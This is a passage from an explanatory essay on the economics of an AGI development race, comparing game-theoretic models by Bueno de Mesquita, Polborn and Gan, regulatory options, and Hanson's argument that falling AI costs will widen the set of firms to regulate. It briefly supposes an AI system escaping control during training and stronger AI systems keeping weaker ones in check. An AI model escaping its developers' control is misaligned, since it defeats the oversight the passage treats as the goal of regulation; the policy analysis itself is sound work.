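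Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also identify a critical number of firms above which every firm races even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches. A firm that stays out will suffer from a disaster anyway, so it may as well try to win. Suppose a disaster would cost each firm $100 billion and has a 40% chance of happening whether or not any one firm joins the race. Staying out is then worth minus $40 billion. A firm that joins faces the same risk but has, say, a one-in-three chance of winning. Its chance of winning without a disaster is one third of 60%, or 20%, so a $60 billion prize adds $12 billion. Joining is therefore worth minus $28 billion, which is better than staying out. The firm would still prefer that nobody raced, so it can sincerely call for regulation while it spends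 billions on the race.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find four policies that can sometimes help: fewer firms, rules on resources such as computing power, binding commitments to go slowly, and a cautious public project. Limits on resources are the hardest to get right, because their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but more dangerous when it is above. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda favours both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A credible promise by one firm to be careful should also lead its rivals to slow down, and a public project that put safety first could have the same effect.

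Other models of the race disagree about how the number of firms affects safety. A year earlier, Polborn had reached nearly the opposite conclusion on his own in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In his model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and the danger depends only on the least cautious player. A single developer is the safest and two are the worst. Recklessness then declines as more join, because slightly looser restrictions add less to a player's chance of winning in a crowded field. His formula implies, however, that three players are less reckless than two only if their gain from winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe.

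The table compares the simple race, Gan's scenario and Polborn's formula. The last column assumes that the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe.

| Developers | Risk of disaster in the simple race | Chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario | Temptation to be reckless in Polborn's model (two developers = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 53% | 100 |
| 3 | 40% | 75% | 90 |
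| 4 | 43% | 81% | 77 |
| 5 | 44% | 81% | 66 |

Nobody has data that could decide between these models. Their conclusions differ partly because they make different assumptions about danger. In the simple race, a rival's carelessness matters only if that rival wins, whereas in Polborn's model any player can destroy everyone. His model better fits an escape during training, since an AI system can break out of the third-placed laboratory too. But in his model the most reckless player sets the level of risk for everyone, which weakens his argument that having more developers is safer. A tenth developer that cares more about winning than the other nine could undo the benefit of having more developers.

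Both kinds of model imply that one developer would be safer than several competing ones, and Gan finds that a rule binding all of them does far better than one company's restraint. But a merger would also leave the regulator with one fewer company to compare and give the remaining companies more political weight. These models of the race include neither effect, so it would be rash to conclude from them that governments should encourage mergers. A binding rule on how fast developers may go would bring some of the same safety benefit as a merger without reducing the number of developers.

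### How long concentration will last

The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that regulators will not have a short list of companies for long. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year (between threefold and thirtyfold) over the past four years. At tenfold a year, what costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in three years. A regulator trying to control every system of a given power would soon have to watch many more companies and countries, and ordinary computers as well as specialised data centres. Hanson sees no clear line between AI and other software, and expects the regulator's powers to keep growing, as agencies' powers often do. He thinks it would eventually need something like a world government.

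His figure is for the cost of using AI, which can fall faster than the cost of training a model from scratch. If training costs fell threefold a year, the $1 billion run would still cost $37 million after three years. That is too much for a hobbyist but affordable for thousands of companies. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also skip pretraining and pay only for further reinforcement learning.

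One reply is that the rules could cover only the most capable models at any time, dropping older levels of capability as new ones appeared. The list would stay short however cheap older models became. Hanson accepts that this might make sense if the only danger is that the most powerful systems escape control, because stronger systems could keep weaker ones in check. The approach doesn't work for a danger that stays the same. A model that can shut down a poorly protected hospital today will still be able to do so in three years, unless the hospital has improved its defences.

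Hanson also points out that strict rules would undermine this solution. If a regulator holds the leaders back, the followers catch up and need regulating too. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models lag American ones by seven months, so a one-year halt at the American frontier would let them catch up, unless their progress depends on copying American models. A moving threshold therefore keeps the list short only if the regulator lets the frontier move. A short delay to fix known faults would be easier to sustain than a long one. A reader of Overcoming Bias argued that haste is making companies careless and that nearly half the risk of an unregulated race comes from foolish mistakes, which more time could prevent.

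Voluntary restraint also becomes less likely as the number of developers grows. If each competitor has an independent 10% chance of refusing to stop, the chance that at least one will continue is 10% for a developer with one rival and 61% for a developer with nine.

Growth in the number of developers would hurt direct control by experts most. With ten resident experts at each, 200 developers would need 2,000 experts, and nobody knows where to find that many. Rules that need less judgement, such as waiting periods, would stay workable for longer, although officials would still have to find every developer and check its records.

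Liability works better than direct control when there are many developers, because it doesn't need an inspector at each company. But it still gets weaker as their number grows, because small developers can't pay for large accidents. A developer worth $1 trillion can pay for $10 billion of damage, but one worth $1 billion can pay for only a tenth of it. Victims would also find it harder to prove whose model had harmed them. Liability should still work for ordinary accidents with 200 developers, though it is already inadequate for the largest accidents with eight.
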